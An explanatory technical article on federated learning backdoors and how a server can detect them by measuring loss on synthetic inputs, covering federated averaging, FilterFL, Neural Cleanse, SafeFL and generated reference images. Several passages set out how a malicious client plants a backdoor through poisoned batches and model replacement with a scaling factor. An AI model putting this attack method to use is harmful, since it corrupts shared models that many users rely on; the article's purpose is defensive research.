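# Detecting backdoored global models in federated learning through loss on synthetic inputs

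## Federated learning, backdoors and what the server can inspect

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the current model to these owners, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method for data on mobile devices, which is often private, large, or both. Google has since used it for next-word prediction and other features on Android phones, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, also mention systems for hospital records and bank fraud.

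This arrangement keeps the data private, but it gives the server few ways to check what a client did during training. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour in which the model assigns inputs containing a certain pattern (the trigger) to a class the attacker chose (the target class) and classifies other inputs as usual. For example, an image classifier might recognise ordinary photographs correctly but label any photograph with a small coloured square in one corner as "bird". In one family of defences, the server looks for backdoors using synthetic inputs, which it makes by optimisation or with a generative model. It then measures how much easier these inputs have become to classify from one version of the shared model to the next.

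### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. In the standard algorithm, federated averaging, a round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the global model, meaning the shared model as it stands at the start of the round.
2. Each of these clients trains the global model on its own data and sends back the result, the client model. Some systems send only the difference from the global model, which carries the same information.
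3. The server averages the client models, parameter by parameter. The outcome is the aggregated model.
4. The aggregated model becomes the global model of the next round. Plain federated averaging makes this step automatic; a defence can put a check in front of it.

The average in the third step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k},$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total over the $K$ clients in the round. Research on backdoors often uses equal weights of $1/K$ instead. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, give the reason: a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

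Suppose that ten clients take part with equal weights, and that one parameter of the global model has the value 0.50. Nine honest clients return values that average 0.50, and the tenth, which has trained its model to respond to a trigger, returns 0.80. The aggregated value is (9 × 0.50 + 0.80) / 10 = 0.53. Only a tenth of the attacker's change survives the averaging, and honest training in later rounds may shrink it further. To make the aggregated value 0.80, the attacker has to submit 3.50.

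In practice the honest clients will not agree so neatly, because their data differ. One person's phone holds that person's photographs and messages, which do not represent the whole population. Client datasets that differ in distribution are called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"). Experimenters often simulate these differences by dividing a public dataset among clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a random rule for splitting a whole into shares. Its parameter α controls how uneven the shares are, and a smaller α makes the clients differ more. Dao and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.9 in earlier work on backdoors and used 0.5.

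### How a client plants a backdoor

The simplest method is to poison the data. The client adds the trigger to some of its training images, changes their labels to the target class, and then trains as usual. In the *BackFed* experiments, the attacker did this to 20 of the 64 images in every training batch. The other 44 kept their correct labels, which helps the model stay accurate on ordinary inputs while it learns the backdoor.

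A client can also alter the model itself, since nobody supervises its training. It can change the learning rate, add terms to the training objective, or multiply the resulting parameters before sending them. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, demonstrated how much this adds. In their attack, model replacement, the client first trains a model $X$ that does both the ordinary task and the backdoor task. It then submits

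$$\tilde{L} = G + \gamma\,(X - G),$$

where $G$ is the global model and the factor $\gamma$ is large enough to undo the averaging. This is the 3.50 of the example above, with $\gamma = 10$. The attack works best when training has nearly converged, because the changes from honest clients then mostly cancel out and the aggregated model lands close to $X$.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, of which 10 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a particular feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. The trigger here is a natural feature of the scene, so nobody has to edit the image. One malicious client in one round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually, and accuracy on the ordinary task did not suffer. Poisoned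 data without the scaling failed to introduce the backdoor in a single round. The scaling factor in this experiment was 100 rather than 10, because the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average in each round.

Attackers can thus insert a backdoor in one round or over many. A one-round attack relies on scaling, which makes the client's model conspicuously large. An attack over many rounds needs no scaling, but the attacker must control more clients, or at least clients that the server selects often. Dao and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, with a fixed pixel pattern as the trigger and an attacker who controlled 10% of the clients. Under plain averaging, the one-round attack sent 99.4% of triggered images to the target class, while the attack spread over 300 rounds sent 58.2%. When the server capped the size of each client's change, the one-round attack's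 success rate fell to 0.0%, but the slow attack's fell only to 48.9%. A defence that stops a one-round attack may therefore do little against a slow one. Under plain averaging, the slow attack's success rate also stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attacker had stopped.

Only the clients selected for a round can affect it, so the number of clients an attacker controls is a poor guide to what happens in that round. One round may contain no poisoned client model and the next may contain several. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks involving several malicious clients, argue that the sequence of malicious updates that reach the average determines the exposure. In their experiments, additional attackers raised the backdoor's success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that timing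 also matters. In a word-prediction model, backdoors planted in very early rounds soon disappeared, whereas those planted after round 1,000, as the model was converging, tended to last a long time.

### Accuracy, attack success and loss

Researchers judge an attack by two numbers. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Lian and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, a model with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of about 10%, because a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images are birds, the target class.

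Main-task accuracy does not reveal a backdoor because ordinary test inputs do not carry the trigger. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten backdoors at once in a word-prediction model, its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%, well within its normal fluctuation. The attack success rate would reveal the backdoor, but the server cannot compute it. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) points out that only the attacker knows which inputs to try. In published experiments, researchers can measure the rate because they planted the backdoor themselves.

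A third quantity, the cross-entropy loss, is what the server can work with. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the loss of an input $x$ for a class $c$ is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that class:

$$\ell(x, c) = -\log p_c(x).$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30, a probability of 0.50 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. A low loss means that the model assigns the class a high probability. The loss also reflects changes in probability that are too small to alter the predicted label. If an image's probability of "bird" rises from 0.02 to 0.30, the loss falls from 3.91 to 1.20, even though another class may still be the most likely. This sensitivity is useful when averaging has diluted the poisoned model.

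### What the server can and cannot see

At the end of a round, the server holds the previous global model, the aggregated model and usually every client model, but no client data. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes a detection system named FedMAST, likewise assumes that the server observes the updates and some information about the protocol but has no trusted reference dataset. Other defences give the server a small clean dataset that resembles the clients' data. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, consider this unrealistic because the server can hardly know the distribution of data that never leave the clients' devices.

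Even the client models may be hidden from the server, because they can leak the data they were trained on. In a typical word-prediction model, for example, some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so the server could tell from the changed parameters which words the user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) proposes hiding the individual updates, since the server needs only their sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

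Suppose three clients have the values 4, 7 and 2. The first and second agree on 5, the first and third on 3, and the second and third on 8. The clients then send 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, 7 − 5 + 8 = 10 and 2 − 3 − 8 = −9. The server can't work out a client's value from the number that client sends, but the three numbers add up to 13, as do the original values. The actual protocol does the arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so that each message looks uniformly random, and it can recover if up to a third of the clients drop out.

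Secure aggregation lets the server see the complete aggregated model but not the individual client models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the server therefore cannot detect an anomalous update or trace it to a client. According to Daly and colleagues, Google's earlier deployed system used secure aggregation and later a successor called Willow. In the newer system behind Google's Android keyboard, phones upload encrypted training data to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of server hardware that run only approved programs. The operator sees only what those programs release. Since training now happens on the server, a malicious phone could presumably still contribute poisoned data but would have no client model to alter. The operator could test a released model for backdoors, but any test of individual contributions would have to be part of the approved program.

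### Why the server makes its own test inputs

A backdoor changes how a model responds to certain inputs, so the server needs inputs to test for one. Federated learning withholds client data from the server by design, and a clean public dataset, if a suitable one exists, does not contain the trigger. Andreina and colleagues propose that clients do the testing. Randomly chosen clients compare the aggregated model with earlier global models on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. This method is compatible with secure aggregation, but malicious clients can also vote, so it assumes that they are a minority in each round. It also relies on the backdoor disturbing error rates on ordinary inputs as a side effect.

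A server can compare the parameters of client models without any inputs, but this works less well when client data are non-IID, because honest models can then differ widely. If the server rejects every unusual model, it loses the variety of data that federated learning is meant to use.

The server can still inspect the models themselves. If a round has planted a new backdoor, the aggregated model responds to the trigger and the previous global model does not, so the difference between the two contains information about the trigger. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) built a defence on this idea in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* and later named it FilterFL. It generates images that the aggregated model classifies with confidence but the previous global model cannot place in any class. The reasoning holds only if the previous global model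 was clean. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that honest learning changes the model too, so some of the generated images will reflect that learning.

Loss on synthetic inputs can help determine whether a round has introduced a backdoor when measured on the aggregated model, and who introduced it when measured on the client models. FilterFL generates images from the aggregated model and then runs them through the client models to decide which clients to exclude. Dou and colleagues' SafeFL builds a synthetic dataset from a series of past global models and scores only client models. One version treats a client as benign if its loss is below the round's median and flags the others. This rule can rank clients by suspicion, but it cannot establish that an attack took place because it would flag about half of the clients even in a round with no attack.

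The distinction also determines how the server can respond to a suspected backdoor. If it sees the client models, it can remove the suspicious ones and average the rest. Under secure aggregation it can test only the aggregated model, so the obvious response to an alarm is to discard the whole round, including the honest contributions, and keep the previous global model, as Andreina and colleagues do.

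## How the synthetic inputs are generated

FilterFL generates its test images using only the global model and the aggregated model, so a server could do this part even under secure aggregation. The method has two stages, and each trains its own conditional generator, a neural network that turns random noise and a class label into an image for that class. Yang and colleagues call this a conditional generative adversarial network, though such a system normally also trains a second network against the generator to tell generated images from real ones. FilterFL has no real images, and its generator instead learns from the outputs of the global model and the aggregated model, which stay fixed. The generator starts from random parameters each time.

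### Stage 1: images that only the aggregated model can classify

In stage 1 the generator produces one image $x_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, and the server trains it to minimise

$$L_1=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[\gamma\,\mathrm{std}\big(p^{\mathrm{old}}(x_c)\big)+(1-\gamma)\big(1-p^{\mathrm{agg}}_c(x_c)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p^{\mathrm{old}}(x_c)$ is the global model's list of class probabilities for $x_c$, std is the standard deviation of that list, and $p^{\mathrm{agg}}_c(x_c)$ is the probability that the aggregated model gives to class $c$.

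The standard deviation measures how far the global model's class probabilities are from being equal. With ten classes, it is zero if every class gets a probability of 0.10, and 0.27 if one class gets 0.91 and the other nine get 0.01 each. The other term measures how far the aggregated model is from certainty about class $c$. It falls from 0.90 to 0.05 as the probability of class $c$ rises from 0.10 to 0.95. The generator therefore moves towards images for which the global model gives nearly equal class probabilities and the aggregated model gives class $c$ a high probability.

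The weight $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, balances the two aims and is unrelated to the scaling factor in model replacement. At $\gamma = 0$, the generator could produce any image that the aggregated model classifies confidently, even one that the global model already classified just as well. It could produce noise if $\gamma$ were 1. The two terms also have different ranges. The standard deviation cannot exceed 0.30 with ten classes or 0.10 with a hundred, whereas the confidence term can approach 1 in both cases. The same $\gamma$ therefore gives ambiguity less influence when there are many classes.

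The generator searches for images on which the loss falls, so every successful stage 1 image has a large loss drop. If the global model gives class $c$ a probability of 0.10 and the aggregated model gives it 0.95, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.05. That drop alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. It shows that the model learned something during the round, which Yang and colleagues call the round's new knowledge. This includes what the model learned from honest clients as well as any response to a trigger.

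### Stage 2: images that override other images

Unlike the ordinary features of a class, a trigger works on almost any image. If someone overlays a faint picture of a bird on a picture of a truck, a classifier may assign the result to either class. A trigger for "bird" makes the backdoored model classify the picture as a bird whatever else it contains. Yang and colleagues saw this difference in a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits and based stage 2 on it.

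A second generator produces a candidate trigger $t_c$ for each class. The server has no photographs on which to try the candidates, so it uses the images from stage 1. It adds the candidate, pixel by pixel, to the stage 1 images of all the other classes, and subtracts it from the stage 1 image of class $c$:

$$x'_k = x_k + t_c \quad (k \neq c), \qquad x'_c = x_c - t_c.$$

The generator then minimises

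$$L_2=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[\gamma\,\underset{k}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathrm{std}\big(p^{\mathrm{old}}(x'_k)\big)+\lambda\,\underset{k\neq c}{\mathrm{mean}}\big(1-p^{\mathrm{agg}}_c(x'_k)\big)+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\,p^{\mathrm{agg}}_c(x'_c)\Big].$$

The term weighted by $\gamma$ again rewards ambiguity under the global model, now averaged over all the altered images. It discourages clear pictures of class $c$, which the global model would also classify as $c$. This confines the search to what changed during the round.

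The term weighted by $\lambda$ rewards a candidate for causing other images to be classified as $c$. This is difficult because stage 1 generated each of those images so that the aggregated model would confidently assign it to a different class.

The remaining weight, $1-\gamma-\lambda$, applies to the subtraction term. If the stage 1 image of class $c$ contains the trigger, removing the trigger should make the aggregated model less sure of class $c$, which makes the term small.

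Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the global model remains completely ambiguous about all the altered images. Adding one candidate to the other images raises the probability of "bird" to 0.9 on average, and subtracting it from the bird image lowers the probability to 0.2. Its loss is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12. Adding a second candidate, made of ordinary feathers, raises the probability only to 0.3, and subtracting it leaves 0.6, so its loss is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.52. Because training lowers the loss, it will move the generator away from the feathers and towards the trigger.

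$L_2$ requires only that the candidate have the same effect on the aggregated model as the attacker's pattern, so the two can look different. The generator returns a candidate for every class in every round, even if no one attacked, because the loss has no way to indicate that no trigger was found. FilterFL makes that judgement later, when it checks how confidently each client model assigns the candidates to their classes.

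The combinations make stage 2 require more computation than stage 1. Each of the $C$ candidates produces $C$ altered images, so one pass over all the classes involves 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both models must classify every image.

### Honest learning can look like an attack

Stage 2 is needed because the model also learns from honest clients, and it learns a great deal from them in the first rounds of training. It may go from failing to recognise trucks to recognising most of them within a few rounds. A stage 1 image for "truck" will then contain features of real trucks, and an honest client with many trucks in its data will return a model that confidently classifies the image as a truck. If FilterFL treated the image as a trigger, it would exclude that client.

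Non-IID data make the problem last longer. Suppose only a few clients hold many pictures of a rare traffic sign. When the server selects one of these clients, the model suddenly improves on that sign because of a single client model. A backdoor from a single attacker produces much the same pattern. Yang and colleagues warn that confusing the two can cause the defence to miss poisoned models, slow down training or prevent it from converging.

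A 2023 experiment tested the value of stage 2 by removing it and passing the stage 1 images straight to the step that excludes client models. The data came from GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The server selected 10 of the 100 clients per round. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients and attacked whenever the server selected one of them.

| Client data | Accuracy with stage 2 | Attack success with stage 2 | Accuracy without stage 2 | Attack success without stage 2 |
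|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 96.36% | 0.11% | 85.51% | 0.13% |
| α = 1 | 95.57% | 0.14% | 71.2% | 1.32% |
| α = 0.5 | 95.45% | 0.14% | 94.68% | 41.61% |
| α = 0.1 | 96.04% | 0.48% | 93.31% | 89.69% |

With IID data, stage 1 alone still stopped the attack, but it lowered main-task accuracy by almost 11 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the defence wrongly excluding honest client models. At α = 1, accuracy fell further. When the clients differed more, accuracy recovered, but the attack began to succeed. Its success rate reached 89.69% at α = 0.1, not far below the 98.79% measured with no defence. They explain that accuracy recovered because the defence could no longer tell triggers from ordinary features and let many poisoned models into the average, after which training converged at its normal speed.

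The experiment gives good reason to keep stage 2, although it probably makes the stage 1 images look worse than they are. All other settings stayed the same, including the confidence threshold above which FilterFL excludes a client model. A threshold that suits stage 2 candidates may not suit images full of ordinary features, and choosing a separate one for the stage 1 images might have narrowed the gap. The results also cover only one dataset and one kind of attack, and the explanation is based on accuracy and attack success, without a count of the honest clients excluded.

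The loss functions and figures above date from 2023. *FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the method, published at a computer security conference. It keeps the two conditional generators and produces one sample per class, and it still excludes a client model that confidently classifies a sample into its intended class. The second stage is now called backdoor filtering instead of trigger filtering, which fits better because the generated sample need not resemble the trigger. The 2023 summary of results highlighted that the defence worked even when 80% of the clients were malicious, whereas the 2025 summary emphasises performance when client data differ greatly.

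### Trigger inversion, the older method

The idea of reconstructing a trigger from a model is older than FilterFL and comes from ordinary, centralised machine learning. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, examines a single finished model with the help of some clean images. For each class $c$, it searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that together send the clean images to that class:

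$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,\;c\big)+\beta\,\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The mask sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The last term penalises large masks, with weight $\beta$. This penalty is needed because a big enough patch can turn any image into any class, for example by covering the truck with a whole bird. In a backdoored model, a small patch should be enough for the target class, since the attacker trained the model to respond to one. The method therefore looks for a class whose patch is unusually small compared with those for other classes.

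A federated server usually has no clean images to use as $x$. In FLIP, a defence designed for federated learning, honest clients instead reconstruct possible triggers using their own data. They add these triggers to their training images and keep the correct labels, so that their models learn to ignore the patterns. The server does not need to see the data, but it also gets no test inputs. FLIP weakens backdoors through training and does not check whether a round has introduced one.

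Stage 2 of FilterFL resembles trigger inversion, but it uses the images from stage 1 instead of clean photographs and the global model instead of a penalty on trigger size. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach, while FilterFL looks for one that has become easy to reach since the last round, so it needs an earlier model for comparison. Trigger inversion doesn't need an earlier model, so it can also examine a backdoor that was inserted long ago, if suitable images are available.

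### SafeFL: data that reproduce early training

SafeFL generates inputs meant to reflect honest training, and a client model is suspicious if its loss on them is high. FilterFL's inputs are instead meant to contain the trigger, so a client model is suspicious if it classifies them confidently.

The server first saves a series of early global models, which Dou and colleagues call the trajectory. In their experiments, the trajectory contained 25 models for CIFAR-10 and for two datasets of handwritten characters, and 30 for two datasets of more varied images. The server then constructs a small dataset that would move a model along the same trajectory if the model were trained on it. This technique comes from dataset condensation, which compresses the effect of a large training set into a few synthetic examples.

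If $w^{s}$ is the global model at round $s$, and $w^{s+\Delta}$ is the one $\Delta$ rounds later, the server looks for inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ that solve

$$\min_{X,\,Y}\;\lVert \hat{w}-w^{s+\Delta}\rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{w}=f(X,Y,w^{s},\Delta),$$

where $f(X,Y,w^{s},\Delta)$ is the model that results from starting at $w^{s}$ and training for $\Delta$ steps on the synthetic data. The expression being minimised is the squared distance between the parameters of that model and those of the real one. The procedure for CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

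1. Pick a starting round $s$ at random from the first 10. Since $\Delta$ was 15, the comparison model then lies within the 25 that the server saved.
2. Starting from the global model of that round, train for 15 steps on the current synthetic data.
3. Compute the squared distance to the global model 15 rounds later.
4. Change the pixels and the labels slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and start again.

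Dou and colleagues repeated this 5,000 times to produce 100 examples. The server carried out 75,000 training steps in total, and in each repetition it also had to calculate how each pixel affected the outcome of 15 consecutive steps. The server generates the examples only once, when the trajectory is complete, and uses them for the rest of training. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they used 10,000 repetitions but still only 100 examples, fewer than one per class. The labels can partly compensate for this, because gradient descent can turn a label into a mixture of several classes.

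The images do not have to look like the clients' data, since the objective compares only parameters. However, 15 steps on the synthetic data must be able to reproduce the effect of 15 rounds of real training. That is a reasonable assumption in the system that Dou and colleagues describe, where a client takes one training step per round. In many systems, clients pass over their data several times before sending an update, so the synthetic data would have to reproduce far more training in the same number of steps.

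An attacker could corrupt the trajectory by sending poisoned models in the early rounds. The synthetic data would then be optimized to reproduce the poisoned trajectory, and might even favour the attacker's later models. To prevent this, the server groups the client models from each early round using K-means clustering and averages only the largest group. Dou and colleagues reason that most clients are honest and that honest clients' models resemble one another.

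Both assumptions can fail. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that honest clients form a dense group, with malicious clients outside it, only when the data are IID. Honest models trained on very different data may split into several groups, and a set of nearly identical poisoned models could then be the largest group.

Whether honest clients form a majority also depends on which clients take part in a round. In Dou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, 30 of the 100 clients were malicious and all 100 took part in every round by default, so honest clients were always the majority. If the server drew 10 clients at random, as in the FilterFL experiments, malicious clients would form a majority in about 4% of rounds. The chance of at least one such round in the 24 that lead to the 25th model would be about 60%. In such a round the clustering would probably keep the wrong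 group, though this would not necessarily ruin the synthetic data.

A clean trajectory does not by itself explain why a backdoored client model should have a high loss on synthetic data, which contain no trigger to activate the backdoor. A careful attacker also keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs. Dou and colleagues attribute the high loss to changes that attackers usually make to the direction or size of their updates. In their experiments, the version of SafeFL that clusters the losses reached a detection accuracy of 1.00 on CIFAR-10, even when the attackers divided the trigger among several clients. The loss on synthetic data therefore seems to reflect side effects of an attack rather than the backdoor itself.

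### Images from a text-to-image model

A server can avoid this optimisation by generating images with a text-to-image model, such as the open model Stable Diffusion, which produces images from written descriptions. For CIFAR-10, the server could generate photographs of birds, trucks and the other eight classes in various settings, then use them as reference data when it evaluates client models.

The synthetic images do not come from client data or from any model the attacker has influenced, so a poisoned round cannot corrupt them. The server can generate them before training begins, and its operator can check that they show what was requested. However, the operator must know what the classes mean, and the image generator must be able to produce images of them. Common animals and vehicles are easy to generate, but specialised medical scans or industrial sensor readings may be impossible. Images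 that differ in style from the clients' data can also raise the loss of a clean model as well as a backdoored one.

The server generates the pictures independently of the clients, so they also carry no information about the attacker's trigger. The server can add patterns, such as coloured squares or faint noise, but it has to guess which ones might resemble the real trigger. An exception is a backdoor that responds to a natural feature, such as the green paint on cars in the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. A large and varied set of generated cars might well include some green ones, which an aggregated model with this backdoor would misclassify.

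### Which inputs can contain an unknown trigger

The four approaches differ mainly in whether they take information from the model under suspicion.

| Approach | What it needs | Main cost | Can the inputs contain an unknown trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FilterFL | Previous global model and aggregated model | Training two generators in every round | Yes, if the backdoor entered in this round |
| Trigger inversion | Suspect model and clean images | One search per class for each model | Yes, if a patch can reproduce its effect |
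| SafeFL | Early global models and an honest majority | One long optimisation | Not by design |
| Text-to-image generation | Class descriptions and a suitable image model | One batch of pictures | Only by chance, mostly for natural features |

This matters most for a server that can test only the aggregated model. Like main-task accuracy, inputs without a trigger reveal little about whether that model has a backdoor. SafeFL can use such inputs because it compares many client models within one round and looks for outliers. A server with only the aggregated model can compare it only with those from earlier rounds.

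FilterFL's inputs work best for comparing a model with its predecessor, but the server has to run the generators in every round. It could save work by running them only occasionally. But if it compared just the latest two models each time, a backdoor that entered during a skipped round would already be in the previous global model, and the ambiguity term would steer the generator away from it. To catch such a backdoor, the server would have to compare the aggregated model with the last global model it had checked. Those two models would differ by more than one round of honest learning, so stage 2 would have more of it to filter out.

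The additions and subtractions in stage 2 also favour triggers that behave like a pattern laid over the image, such as a coloured square. A trigger can instead be a slight warping of the whole image. The warping moves different pixels in every image, so no single pattern reproduces it exactly. The generator may still find another pattern that produces the same response from the backdoored model, but neither loss function guarantees that one exists.

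## How the loss on synthetic inputs changes when a backdoor enters

FilterFL compares two models that are only one round apart, so a backdoor will stand out only if the aggregated model has learned much of it in that round. This is plausible because models tend to learn backdoors faster than they learn ordinary classes, an observation Yang and colleagues take from earlier work. For example, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that early in training, the loss falls faster on the backdoor task than on the ordinary task.

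The likely reason is that a trigger is much simpler than a class. Photographs of trucks vary in colour, angle and background, so a model has to find features that most trucks share and most cars lack. Poisoned images all pair the same pattern with the same label, so the model can lower its loss on all of them by learning that one association. They also push the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up, while the effects of varied truck photographs partly cancel out.

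*Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) describes an extreme case. Clients jointly train a generator, which produces medical images, and a discriminator, which distinguishes them from real ones. If a client's real images carry a trigger, the discriminator overfits to the trigger and separates real from generated images perfectly. The generator then gets no useful feedback, and its loss stays high or diverges.

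Attackers can also train for longer than honest clients. In FilterFL's experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, malicious clients made ten passes over their data, compared with one for honest clients. On CIFAR-10, malicious clients made six passes instead of two but used a tenth of the learning rate, so they probably changed their models less than honest clients did. The backdoor still reached an attack success rate of 92.80% without a defence. The backdoor evidently needs little training, although this attack had 2,000 rounds.

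### An experiment with handwritten digits

Yang and colleagues tested whether one round of training is enough for a backdoor to show up in generated images. They trained two copies of an MNIST-trained model for one more round, one on clean data and the other on poisoned data with "2" as the target class. For each copy, they trained a generator to produce ten images, one per digit, that the copy could classify but the original model could not. The original model represented the global model, and each copy represented an aggregated model.

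Among the images generated for the two copies, only the poisoned copy's image for "2" contained parts of the trigger. The researchers then ran the images through both copies and showed the results for "2" and "9". The poisoned copy clearly classified the image with the trigger as a "2", but the clean copy's output for it was ambiguous. Neither copy clearly classified the images without the trigger, even those generated for that copy.

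The generator was optimized to the same extent in every case, but it produced an image with a very low loss only where there was a backdoor. One more round of clean training had apparently changed the model too little for the generator to produce such an image.

The researchers also laid the trigger image over the other generated images and over real digits, and the poisoned copy classified all of them as "2". Laying a real "2" over other digits did not reliably have this effect. FilterFL's second stage relies on this difference.

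The experiment's conditions favoured the backdoor. The original model was already trained, so it had little left to learn from clean data. In the early rounds of federated training, honest learning would produce much clearer images. The poisoned copy also kept everything it had learned, whereas the server in a federated round would average it with honest client models.

### Calculating the loss drop

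The loss drop expresses the comparison between the two models as one number. For a synthetic input $x$ made for class $c$, it is

$$d(x,c)=\ell^{\mathrm{old}}(x,c)-\ell^{\mathrm{agg}}(x,c)=\log\frac{p_c^{\mathrm{agg}}(x)}{p_c^{\mathrm{old}}(x)},$$

where "old" refers to the previous global model and "agg" to the aggregated model. A positive value means that the aggregated model finds the input easier to place in class $c$. FilterFL does not calculate this quantity itself, because its generators work directly with the probabilities, but they search for images on which it is large.

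Suppose there are ten classes and an image made for "bird" is completely ambiguous to the global model. Each class then has a probability of 0.10, and the loss is ln 10 = 2.30. If the aggregated model gives "bird" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01, a drop of 2.29. If it gives "bird" a probability of 0.40, the loss is 0.92, a drop of 1.39.

The second image has 60% of the largest possible drop, even though the aggregated model gives "bird" a probability of only about 0.40. This is because the loss is logarithmic, so every doubling of the probability lowers it by 0.69, whether from 0.10 to 0.20 or from 0.40 to 0.80. The loss drop therefore reveals a weak response well but is less good at separating a moderate response from a strong one. The loss under the aggregated model helps to separate them, since it is 0.92 for the moderate response and 0.01 for the strong one.

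The largest possible drop in loss also depends on the number of classes. For an image that is ambiguous to the global model, it is 2.30 with ten classes, 3.76 with the 43 classes of GTSRB and 4.61 with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Without the requirement of ambiguity, the drop would have no such limit. If an image's probability of "bird" rose from 0.001 to 0.10, its loss would drop by 4.61, although the aggregated model would still give "bird" a low probability.

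Averaging the client models makes the drop in loss smaller. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that all the scores for a triggered image start out equal and that poisoned training raises the score for "bird" by 8. The poisoned client model then gives "bird" a probability of 0.997. If scores averaged the way parameters do, one such client among ten would raise the score in the aggregated model by only 0.8.

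| Poisoned client models out of ten | Probability of "bird" in the aggregated model | Loss | Loss drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.71 |

Real networks do not average this simply. An attacker can also undo the dilution by scaling its update, and the generator may find an image that provokes a stronger response than the trigger does. Even so, the aggregated model will often respond less strongly than the client model that introduced the backdoor, so the backdoor is harder to detect in the aggregated model. Detection becomes harder still if the attacker inserts the backdoor gradually.

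### Why the drop is not zero in an honest round

Once training has nearly converged, the average loss on ordinary images barely changes from one round to the next. It changes more on images that a generator has optimised to show a contrast between two models. Any two models differ somewhere, and the generator searches for the inputs on which they differ most, so it will usually find some drop in loss even if every client was honest.

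The image with a drop of 1.39 could easily come from such a round. The server has to compare each round's drop with the drops the same procedure produces in honest rounds, because if it raised an alarm whenever the drop was above zero, it would raise one almost every time.

That baseline changes during training. The drops should become smaller as the model converges, though with non-IID data they may remain irregular.

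The baseline also depends on how long the server trains the generator. Yang and colleagues varied this on CIFAR-100 with very uneven client data (α = 0.1). With two training steps per round, the attack success rate was 87.60%. It fell to 3.88% with five steps and 0.60% with ten, and twenty steps brought no further improvement. These figures come from the complete defence, which uses the generated images to exclude client models, but they imply that training the generator too briefly can miss a backdoor that longer training would find. If a server changed the number of steps partway through federated training, it could no longer compare its loss drops with earlier ones.

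### Fixed and regenerated inputs

A server can generate a set of inputs once and score every later model on it, or generate new inputs each round. The losses mean different things in the two cases. The table below uses invented numbers for a server that tests each round's aggregated model both ways. An attacker plants a backdoor with the target class "bird" in round 103, and the server does not remove it.

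| Round | Loss of a fixed bird image | Loss drop of a new bird image made in that round | Loss of the image made in round 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 2.33 |
| 102 | 0.41 | 1.05 | 2.30 |
| 103 | 0.40 | 2.25 | 0.05 |
| 104 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The fixed image's loss is easy to interpret across rounds. The input stays the same, so any change must come from the model. But the server made this image before the attack and it does not contain the trigger, so its loss hardly changes in round 103. A fixed set of images can reveal a new backdoor only through side effects, or if it happens to include something similar to the trigger.

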